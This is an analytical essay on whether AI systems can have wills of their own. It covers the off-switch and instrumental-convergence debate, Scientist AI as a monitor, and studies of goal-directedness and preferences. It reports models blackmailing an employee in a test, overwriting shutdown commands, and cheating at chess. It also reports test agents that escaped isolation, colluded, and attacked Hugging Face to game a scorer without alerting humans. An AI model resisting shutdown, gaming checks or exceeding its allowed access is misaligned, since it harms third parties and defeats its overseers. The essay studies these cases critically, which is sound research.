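Andler and Khamassi accept much of the sceptics' case. They distinguish original autonomy from derived autonomy, and illustrate derived autonomy with a submarine that fetches an object from a wreck. The submarine "determines" its course and "decides" how to reach the object, but its operator chose the mission, and it would do nothing without a programmer's instructions. They agree with the philosophers who complain that roboticists misuse the word "autonomy". A chess robot, they write, is not free to announce that it would prefer to watch other people play today. This example is similar to Ganascia's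 disobedient car, and they reach the same conclusion as he does.

But they think the gap has narrowed. Earlier robots chose only their actions, while some of today's robots also choose sub-goals. A robot whose final goal is to acquire knowledge decides for itself how to explore, and the chess robot decides whether to practise handling the pieces or read another book on openings.

They use a maze to explain why engineers allow this. A robot has to find an exit that its programmer knows is in the north. The programmer tests a group of robots, keeps those that do best, varies their settings at random and repeats the process. If he scores them by how close they get to the exit, he will favour robots that head north. But if the only way out first leads a long way south, every robot that starts down the right path scores badly and is discarded. The longer the detour, the smaller the chance that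 any robot ever completes it. The programmer can fix this by adding a bonus for taking a route that no robot has tried. Some robots that go south then survive long enough for their successors to find the corridor that leads back north.

This can support either side. The programmer set both the final goal and the bonus, so even the robot's curiosity is an aim he gave it. But the robot got out of the maze only because he rewarded it for going where he would not have sent it.

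Andler and Khamassi argue that a system would need some capacity to set its own goals to reach the general intelligence that the AI industry says it wants, because it would have to find new problems as well as solve the ones people give it. If they are right, companies have a motive to give machines more of this capacity, which weakens Ganascia's claim that nobody would want a machine with autonomy in the strict sense. Neither author treats success as assured, and one thinks general intelligence of this kind is unlikely ever to arrive.

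They also give an example of how a harmless goal can go wrong. A roboticist wants an object moved as fast as possible, and the robot throws it and breaks it. He doesn't think to say that the object should arrive in one piece, because people who have grown up among other people take that for granted. The robot does exactly what he asks and is not rebelling, so he can prevent the accident only by foreseeing it. The more freedom he gives the robot to choose its methods, the more he has to foresee.

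### Who answers for the machine

The sceptics' most important reply is the political argument that talk of machines with wills draws attention away from the people who build and sell them. Canguilhem had already complained that such talk let decision-makers hide behind the machine.

Andler and Khamassi make this argument at length, although they take dangerous AI seriously. They point out that military robots with very limited abilities have injured and even killed people by mistake over the past twenty years, so a machine can be dangerous without general intelligence or a high degree of autonomy. They also cite decisions made by people, such as Meta ignoring internal warnings about Instagram's effect on teenage girls' body image and Google dropping its rule against using AI for weapons or surveillance. They suggest that the real threat to humanity may be a handful of immensely powerful men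 determined to win the race, whatever the harm to everyone else.

Andler and Khamassi also take up a charge from Ganascia's 2017 book, that the heads of AI companies stand to gain from warning about AI. The warnings advertise the power of their products and make them look like indispensable experts to governments that are considering regulation. This is a fair reason to distrust an executive's warning, but it does not show that the warning is false, and it does not apply to everyone who gives one. Andler and Khamassi themselves name Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who wrote a book about keeping AI systems under control.

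One can hold people responsible without denying machines a will. French law makes the owner of an animal liable for the damage it does, even if it has strayed or escaped, and nobody has to prove that the animal has no will. Likewise, a company could be fully responsible for a machine that had aims of its own, and arguably more to blame for having released such a machine. The sceptics are right that "the machine decided" is a bad excuse, but it would be a bad excuse even if the machine had a will.

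Some of their French critics have attacked them on other grounds. Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher who makes videos under the name Monsieur Phi, criticized Julia's Senate testimony in 2025, largely for its factual errors. Such errors damage a witness's credibility, but they don't show that machines can have aims of their own. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a Paris non-profit more concerned with prevention, helped organize an appeal that year for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI, limits on what systems may do and on what people may do with them. Governments could enforce such limits without deciding whether machines want anything.

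## Intelligence without drives: LeCun, Bengio and their critics

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist, agrees with Ganascia that nobody need fear a revolt of the machines, but he makes a weaker claim. He says that a machine can have drives, but only those its builders give it, because intelligence does not bring wants with it. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Bengio has since become one of the best-known people warning of the danger that LeCun dismisses.

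### Horns and ambition

LeCun made his case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which he published with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Scientific American* in September 2019. They first explain why people expect a clever machine to want power. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them rise in the group and have offspring, so we are used to seeing cleverness and ambition together. But LeCun and Zador define intelligence as only the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, and this ability does not supply the goal itself. Natural selection gave living things their goals in the form of instincts, which even the simplest organisms have. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in.

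Pascal noticed that his machine calculated without showing any will, but he took the observation no further. LeCun and Zador, who do not mention him, explain that animals have a will because those that did not want to eat left few offspring.

LeCun and Zador's evidence about ambition is weaker. They point out that female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and that orangutans mostly live alone. The males of both species do fight over females, so LeCun and Zador connect dominance with testosterone rather than intelligence. These examples show that an intelligent species need not be domineering. But a bull elephant fights because winning gets him a mate, and dominance could be just as useful to a machine pursuing some other goal, even if the machine did not desire dominance for its own sake.

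The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks advanced AI could end in catastrophe, but he agrees with LeCun that intelligence alone would not make a machine want to rule. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only goal might be to make paper clips. He and LeCun disagree about what the machine would do to achieve that goal.

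### Fetching the coffee

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, sums up the main objection to LeCun by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Even a robot with no survival instinct would have staying switched on as an instrumental goal, because it has to keep running to achieve almost any other goal.

Suppose a robot scores 1 for bringing the coffee and 0 for failing, and always takes the course with the highest expected score. A person in the kitchen has a 1 in 100 chance of switching it off on the way. The robot can also press a button that incapacitates this person. Its expected score is 0.99 if it goes straight to the coffee machine and 1 if it presses the button first. So it presses the button, although it has no hostility toward the person and its expected score rises by only 0.01.

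Small changes to the numbers can reverse the result:

| Situation | Score if it goes straight there | Score if it presses first | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.99 | 1.00 | presses |
| Designers set a penalty of 0.05 for pressing | 0.99 | 0.95 | goes straight there |
| Same penalty, but a 10% chance that the person intervenes | 0.90 | 0.95 | presses |
| No penalty and a 1% chance again, but a 30% chance that other people stop a robot that presses | 0.99 | 0.70 | goes straight there |

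The penalty works only while it is larger than the chance that the person intervenes, and it covers only the button. If the robot can lock the kitchen door instead, and nobody thought to penalize that, the comparison is again 1 against 0.99.

Norbert Wiener, who had helped define purposeful behaviour in 1943, gave an early warning of this kind in 1960. If we start a machine that we can't effectively interfere with, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. Wiener worried about wrong purposes, but in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a harmless purpose could be dangerous too. Without special precautions, he wrote, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because all this would help it play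 chess. Bostrom later gave this idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, which means that very different goals lead to the same means.

Omohundro's word "drives" is a little misleading. LeCun uses "drive" to mean something that designers or evolution built in. Omohundro's robot works out that it should protect itself, and would stop doing so if that no longer helped it play chess.

### The argument on Facebook

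LeCun posted the Terminator article on Facebook, where several researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. A commenter, Elliot Olds, first complained that LeCun had never directly answered the point about instrumental goals. He wrote that an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown and seek power. Russell added the example of the coffee robot and its button, and called the result a simple mathematical observation.

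Bengio asked LeCun what he made of this. LeCun gave five answers:

1. Once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and you can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
3. Competent designers would also keep a way to add new terms to the goal when the machine did something they had not foreseen. People use education and laws on one another for the same purpose.
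4. Even the most intelligent machine is a physical object that one can attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

The robot does lose its reason to protect itself after delivering a single cup, but few people would buy a robot to fetch one coffee. Suppose its job is to bring a cup every morning, and each morning there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody switches it off for good before it sets out. It will deliver 99 cups on average. If it disables the switch, it can deliver about 3,650 in ten years. A penalty worth a twentieth of a cup was enough to protect the person on a single errand, but it is far too small here.

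Zador asked who had decided that attacking the person was the best solution. He said people might retaliate, or build robots to protect themselves from other robots, and an all-powerful coffee robot would have endless other options, such as putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid, and that disabling the person was the best solution to the problem as he had defined it, whatever might be true of other problems. Zador answered that if you ask for two numbers that add up to 4, then 642 and −638 are a solution, but not a natural or likely one.

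LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people, and asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, similarly asked why we would build machines that do not share our values. Russell said we do it all the time. The standard method in AI is to fix a goal and let the system optimize it, as social media companies had done with clicks.

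LeCun, who then worked for Facebook, replied that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions of people and then had to take it out. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since people correct bad side effects when they appear. They do, but Facebook's software had no way to resist the correction. The case therefore shows that sensible people set bad goals, but it is little evidence of how easily they could change a goal in a machine that would score higher by stopping them.

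LeCun also claimed that existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such. Russell asked whether anybody had designed climate change. He argued that fossil-fuel companies had pursued profit and outwitted everyone else in the process. Climate change is a better counterexample than the coffee robot because it has already happened, though it is an existential threat only on a fairly pessimistic view.

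By the end, LeCun thought that he and Russell might agree on quite a lot. Nobody can predict everything that a fixed set of incentives will lead to, so people must be able to change a machine's goals and do so whenever bad effects appear. The remaining question was how likely someone was to accidentally build a machine with a bad goal that nobody could change and enough power to threaten humanity. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. A 0.1% chance of losing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, which most people would not call safe.

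Russell's own remedy, which Bengio liked, is to leave the machine uncertain about its goal. Suppose the coffee robot calculates a 90% chance that the person will enjoy the coffee, which is worth 1, and a 10% chance that it will make her ill, which is worth −5. If the robot disables the switch and goes ahead, its expected score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If it leaves the switch alone, and she stops it only when the coffee would make her ill, its expected score rises to 0.9. Leaving the switch alone is still better if she sometimes stops good deliveries by mistake, as long as she stops fewer than five in nine. But the benefit disappears if the robot becomes certain that the coffee is good, so the designers must keep it uncertain for as long as it might be wrong.

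### How many goals lead to trouble

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, thought that everyone in the Facebook thread was confused and that they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, given the world and our beliefs about the machine's possible goals. Russell had described one case in which it is, and Zador had replied that such cases are extremely rare.

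Counting possible goals suggests roughly how one might settle this. Suppose a machine can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we know nothing about its goal, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, so it has a reason to stay on in three cases out of four. If staying on left 99 outcomes open, it would have a reason to stay on in 99 cases out of 100.

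Engineers do not choose goals at random, though, and the count depends on how one divides up the outcomes. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that a rational machine with randomly selected desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keep more options open and preserve its desires. He did not find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

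Gallow's result is about randomly chosen goals. It is a good reason not to assume that every capable machine will seek power, but it doesn't help us predict what a particular machine will do when we know its goal. The robot that brings coffee every morning, for example, delivers far more coffee if its off switch is disabled.

### A machine that can be hungry

LeCun admitted in the Facebook thread that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed one. It works roughly as follows:

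1. A perception module uses sensors to estimate the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model, which is a kind of simulator, predicts what those actions would lead to.
4. A cost module gives the prediction a number, called its energy. A higher number means more "discomfort".
5. The actor looks for the sequence with the lowest energy, carries out the first step, and the cycle starts again.

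The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, and LeCun compares it to pain, pleasure and hunger. The machine's designers fix this part in advance, and the machine cannot change it by learning. The other part, the critic, learns from experience to predict future intrinsic cost.

Here is an invented example, in which a robot with a low battery has a tray to deliver:

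| Plan | Cost of low battery | Cost of late tray | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the tray now | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Recharge, then carry the tray | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Stay put | 4 | 9 | 13 |

The robot recharges first. Andler and Khamassi's chess robot recharged only so that it could play, but this one would go to the charger even if it had no tray to deliver, because its design penalizes a low battery in itself. LeCun's design now included hunger, though in the Facebook thread he had quoted a *Vanity Fair* article, according to which he once told the BBC that nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger and self-preservation.

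Such a robot would come very close to having what Pascal saw in animals, if he meant appetite, as he probably did. It would head for the charger when its battery ran low and back away from a fire, and people who watched it would surely say that it wanted things. Pascal could not have written that this machine does nothing to make one say it has will. He also thought pleasure was only something touching a nerve, so he had little reason to insist on nerves rather than wires. LeCun expects machines of this kind to have the equivalent of emotions.

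But the robot avoids a low battery only because a designer assigned a positive number to that state. If she changed the sign, the robot would run its battery flat, and that would count as success. A dog that lost its appetite would still starve, and starving would still be bad for it. The design also doesn't show whether a high number feels like anything to the robot, which is perhaps why LeCun puts "discomfort" in quotation marks.

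Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that these drives raise Russell's objection again. If a robot with a hunger drive predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to take control of the charger. If people give dull work to a robot with a curiosity drive, it has a reason to escape them. Byrnes says that removing hunger and pain would not be enough, because even a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, creates the same problem.

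LeCun also wants to build in social drives, such as pleasure at people's joy and displeasure at their pain. Byrnes imagines engineers paying people to rate video frames for joy, praise and pain, training a network to predict the ratings, and fixing that network inside the cost module. The robot could then get excellent scores by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It might also find that the network gave even higher scores to films with certain strange textures.

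Byrnes admits that he is guessing at the details, because LeCun describes the social drives in only a few phrases. This is a bigger problem for LeCun than for Byrnes, because LeCun presents his design as a way to make machines controllable but has barely described the part that would control them. Byrnes thinks nobody knows yet what to write in that module, but he does not think the problem is impossible, since most people have such drives and something in their brains must produce them.

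LeCun's design is also in tension with what he said in 2019. In the Facebook thread he insisted that people must be able to change a machine's goals, but in 2022 he wrote that the intrinsic cost must be immune to both learning and outside modification, to stop the machine from drifting into bad behaviour. A machine that can rewrite its own goals is dangerous, but so is one that its makers can't correct. *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017) had already divided the objective into hardwired and trainable parts. In the 2022 design, however, the trainable critic only predicts the hardwired cost, so if the designers got that cost wrong, training would make the critic better at predicting the wrong cost.

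### LeCun's position in 2025 and 2026

LeCun has not changed his mind about drives. In one post, which Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* mocks, he wrote that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". Hinton has proposed giving AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her baby. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*.

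LeCun has also said, in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, that designing the guardrails is easier than people claim because it is rather like designing laws. The comparison counts against him, because people have been writing laws for thousands of years and good lawyers still find loopholes. A machine that plans better than its designers would presumably find more.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025. His new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion to build systems around world models, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). On 16 September 2026, he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026) reports. In Seoul the next month, he called an AI takeover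 science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, according to the journalist Park Ji-eun (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, "Yann LeCun: 'AI ruling humanity is science fiction'").

Machines might be harmless because they are not clever enough to be dangerous, or because they have only the drives we give them. If the first reason is right, they could become dangerous when they improve, and LeCun founded AMI Labs to improve them. If the second is right, more intelligence should make no difference.

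In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. When Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about this and similar incidents, he said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the "sandboxes", the closed environments that should have contained them, for being leaky and horribly designed. If he is right, the agents did not rebel, but Russell's coffee robot is dangerous because it, too, does exactly what somebody asked it to do.

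LeCun called the incidents totally preventable, and perhaps they were. But in 2019 he had reassured people that nobody would be stupid enough to build a powerful machine without proper safeguards, and by 2026 he was saying that one of the world's leading AI companies had built terrible safeguards.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio would rather build systems that have no goals. When he argued for this at a summit in Delhi in February 2026, LeCun replied in a post that the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. LeCun wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He thinks large language models are unsafe because they have none and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. In his view, AI systems should have goals and be designed so that they can do nothing except fulfil those goals within guardrails.

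Bengio worries that nobody can yet reliably choose a machine's goals. He told the World Economic Forum (2026) that today's AIs have "goals that we did not put in" and that go against our instructions. If he is right, LeCun's premise that a machine has only the drives its builders give it needs qualifying, because training may add drives that no builder intended.

Bengio and several colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI in a February 2025 paper. That June he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it. The system has two main parts. One produces theories that might explain the available data and estimates how likely each is to be true. The other answers questions by combining the predictions of those theories, so that the answer reflects the system's uncertainty. Scientist AI is meant to explain and predict without trying to bring anything about.

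In a talk that spring, Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, proposed using such systems to monitor AI agents. Suppose the coffee robot wants to lock the kitchen door, and the rule is to block any action with more than a 5% chance of hurting someone. The Scientist AI considers two theories:

- The kitchen is empty. This has a probability of 70%, and if it is true, locking the door has a 2% chance of hurting someone.
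- Somebody is in the kitchen. This has a probability of 30%, and if it is true, the chance of harm is 40%.

The overall risk is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40% = 13.4%, so the system blocks the action. If it had used only the more likely theory, it would have estimated the risk at 2% and let the robot lock the door.

Bengio's Scientist AI would resemble Pascal's calculator more than LeCun's robot does. He wants a system that can answer almost any question but, like the calculator, has no preference about the result.

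Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that, because of his work at LawZero, he was now "very confident" that one can build AI systems without hidden goals. Fortune attributes his confidence to a line of thinking rather than a single breakthrough. His reasoning may be sound, but it would be more convincing if outsiders had tried hard to find hidden goals in a large working system and failed.

LeCun's objection that every useful system has an objective is partly right, because engineers would train a Scientist AI to be accurate, which is itself an objective. But a weather forecaster can aim to be accurate without wanting rain. Bengio's proposal requires only that the system have no preference about what happens in the world.

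That is hard because predictions can change what they predict. Suppose a bank has an 80% chance of surviving if the system forecasts survival. If the system forecasts failure, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 90% chance of failing. A system that chose whichever forecast was more likely to come true would predict failure, and would probably ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived. Its designers can avoid this by asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, and by training it never to choose an answer for its effects. They would then have to check that the training had worked.

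A predictor can also become part of an agent, and LeCun's 2022 design shows that this might not take much. Its world model only predicts what would happen after each action, and the actor and the cost module turn it into a machine that pursues goals. Somebody with a very good Scientist AI could likewise ask which action was most likely to make him rich, have another program carry out that action, and repeat the process all day. The combined system would behave like an agent with a goal, even though the Scientist AI itself still wanted nothing.

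Bengio knows this and hopes to use it. In his talk he described non-agentic AI as the start of a path towards safe agents. But others could take the same path less carefully, and many companies want to sell agents that book flights and write code. He therefore also calls for regulation, since a technical solution would not be enough on its own.

Ganascia, LeCun and Bengio would all be happy with a machine that had no will, but they disagree about how to get one. Ganascia treats the absence of will as a fact about machines, or at least about existing ones. LeCun treats it as an easy design choice. Bengio thinks engineers have to secure it and then keep other people from undoing their work. If they were given a new machine, Ganascia would see nothing to check, LeCun would want to know which objectives its designers had hardwired, and Bengio would want evidence that training had not added others.

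## Whether today's AI systems behave as if they had aims of their own

Pascal wrote that his machine did nothing that could make anyone say it had a will. Today's AI systems do, since people say every day that a chatbot wants to help or refuses to listen. But people also used to say, wrongly, that nature abhors a vacuum, so we still have to ask whether these systems do anything that justifies such talk.

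Researchers who report that a model "wants" something may have shown any of four quite different things:

| What a study might show | What it means | The same thing in a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed behaviour | The system adjusts to obstacles so as to reach the same result. | It finds the gate shut and goes round by the hedge to its bowl. |
| Stable preferences | The system's choices fit together into one ranking. | It takes meat over bread, bread over turnip, and meat over turnip. |
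| An instrumental goal nobody asked for | The system takes a step that its instructions don't mention, because the step helps. | Its owner sends it for a duck, and it drags a branch out of the way first. |
| An aim adopted against the given ones | The system works against the goals people gave it in order to pursue another. | A trained sheepdog abandons the flock to chase a hare. |

A thing can have one of these without the others. The homing torpedo of 1943 corrected its course towards a ship but had no preferences among ships. The goods on a printed price list are in a perfectly consistent order, but the list takes no action.

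Even all four together would fall short of will in the full human sense. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that having desires about one's own desires is what makes someone a person. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. If he takes it, he acts on a desire he would rather be without. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it. He counted animals and small children as wantons, so the term would cover Pascal's horse, which wants its oats but has no view on whether it should want them.

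### Blocks and keys

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether language models make full use of their abilities when somebody gives them a goal. This is different from asking whether they succeed, since a clumsy dog may try as hard as a nimble one. They put it in a formula:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its own skills allow − random score)

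In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, so two blocks picked at random make 15 cm on average. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy, with a typical error of 10%. A model that measures well enough to reach 17 cm but builds a tower of only 16.5 cm scores (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly and could reach only 16 cm gets the full score of 1 if it reaches 16.

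"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" reports tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. A score of 1 meant that a model made full use of its abilities to pursue the goal it was given. Most models scored below 1 on some tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, remarked that it should probably measure them again, and then built its towers without doing so. Urging a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

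Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their output short, which works against careful measuring. What looks like laziness would then come from an aim that developers gave the models but the prompt does not mention. The test can't show whether this happened, because it measures only how hard a model works towards the goal in the prompt. The researchers also had to leave out the "thinking" models of the time, which often made up the results of their own actions.

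In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way through mazes drawn in text. The model could see the whole maze and moved one square at a time. It made more mistakes in large mazes and in mazes with many walls, but rotating the maze or swapping the start and the finish made no significant difference. In some mazes a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It got through in all 100 attempts. Fetching the key is an instrumental goal, but the researchers had all but asked for it by explaining in the prompt what the key and the door did.

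The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of its runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the exit, and one passed a useless key. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time. It reached the exit in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

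The model's pursuit of keys looks much like the habit of Pascal's parrot, which wiped its beak even when the beak was clean. But the model's moves alone don't show whether it is drawn to keys themselves or wrongly expects to need one, and only the first would be anything like a taste for keys.

### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

A study of stable preferences needs many choices to show whether they are consistent with one another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote down 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented these in pairs to 23 language models and had each model answer A or B. "Prefer" here means only that the model picked one answer over the other.

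A model's choices are inconsistent if they form a circle, as when it picks a parrot over money, money over a holiday, and the holiday over the parrot. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are circles, so a model that answered at random would produce a circle 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, and chose these numbers to fit the model's answers. The chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

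P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a distance into a probability. If *x* has an average value of 1 and *y* of 0, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 92% of the time. The larger the model, the better such a ranking predicted its answers. The ranking also carried over to open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named their own top-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

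These results are good evidence that large models' answers are far from random, but weaker evidence that the models want anything. Larger models also ranked the outcomes more alike, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because they learned from much the same text. A model that had learned what people usually say about parrots and money could give very orderly answers without caring about either. The models also had nothing to give up, unlike Pascal's horse, which shows that it wants its oats by refusing to part with them.

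The answers also depend on the wording. A model may favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the results. A model that always answered A would therefore be scored as indifferent. This is sensible, but the resulting ranking is an average over wordings and may not match the answer to any particular question. From GPT-4o's choices, they calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Yet they note that the same model, asked outright, may deny preferring one country's people to another's. We would call a person who did this a hypocrite and believe his choices rather than his words, but the model's choices are also only words, so it is hard to say which to believe.

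### The blackmailer and the chimpanzee

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, had models play an assistant at a fictional company. The assistant had a goal, and it learned from an email that an employee who might get in the way was having an affair. Some of the models blackmailed him. According to Anthropic's post, excerpted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer it tested were at least sometimes willing to do such things, including corporate espionage. Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. It also said it knew of no such case in real use.

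At face value, the blackmail is an instrumental goal that nobody asked for. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that results like this prove much less than they seem to. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and take the danger of scheming machines seriously, but they think the research is repeating the mistakes of the people who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s.

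The best-known of these apes, a chimpanzee called Washoe, learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", and her admirers took this for a new compound word. But nobody had worked out how often an ape would produce an apt pair of signs by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, then recorded and counted every sign made by his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim had apparently also learned that if he kept signing words like "give", "orange" and "me" in any order, he would eventually get an orange.

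Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the work on AI:

- Some of it relies on anecdotes. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker to get past a test meant to keep out machines, and lied to him by posing as a blind person. It was a researcher who suggested the site for hiring the worker, and the researcher also did the browsing.
- Some of it counts mistakes as plots. In one study OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games, which they accept as cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and an unexpected move may just be a bad one.
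- Some of it sets up the result. Anthropic admitted in its supplementary material that the blackmail story left the model no other way to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure.

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, gave models maths problems and told them partway through to shut themselves down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, which looked like self-preservation. Summerfield and colleagues reply that experiments like this give a model two conflicting orders, to finish the job and to stop. A model might waver in the same way, without alarming anyone, if someone told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better.

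This explanation works well when both orders are equally firm, but less well for the runs in which the model interfered with the shutdown despite explicit instructions not to. Even then, the model may have given too much weight to the maths and none to its own survival. One could test this by interrupting the same maths with a harmless order, such as to start a different set of problems. If models resisted shutdown much more than they resisted switching problems, self-preservation would be a better explanation.

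Summerfield and colleagues compare AI with apes but do not discuss an important difference between the two cases. Terrace's mundane explanation of Nim's signing was that Nim wanted an orange. The researchers had been wrong about his language, but he certainly had will in the sense of appetite. The mundane explanation of an AI model's behaviour is that it did what somebody told it to do or played a part that somebody wrote for it, which accounts for the behaviour without any wanting. Too much suspicion also has dangers, as when people at Port-Royal treated dogs as machines that could not feel pain.

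Summerfield and colleagues also answer the objection that a single alarming case is enough when so much is at stake. They reply that one bad line call doesn't show whether a tennis player is a cheat, and that one has to see whether he does it again. To the objection that a machine able to scheme is dangerous whether or not it is inclined to, they reply that this is a different sort of risk, because people can tell a fully obedient machine what to do. That is true, but it only helps people who foresee everything they need to forbid.

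They also compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a model's character from one performance. But unlike an actor with a prop gun, a model playing a thief can really steal something if it has working passwords.

### What the agents were after at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents harmed a real company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning.

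OpenAI ran a computer-security test on tens of thousands of AI agents at once. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, any other method counted as a failure. But the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs, by mistake, can't be broken into through the intended flaw. Many agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

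The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. They had worked out how to produce the flags without using the flaws, but they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them. They tried to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, an AI classifier found this motive in 97, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. OpenAI had not set up any such scorer, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

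The instructions allowed only one method and the agents knew it, so LeCun's statement that the agents in such incidents were doing exactly what people had asked is not quite right here. METR found that the agents often wrote that their actions were out of bounds. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the whole effort was malicious and did not take part. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. In METR's scan of about 1,300 transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

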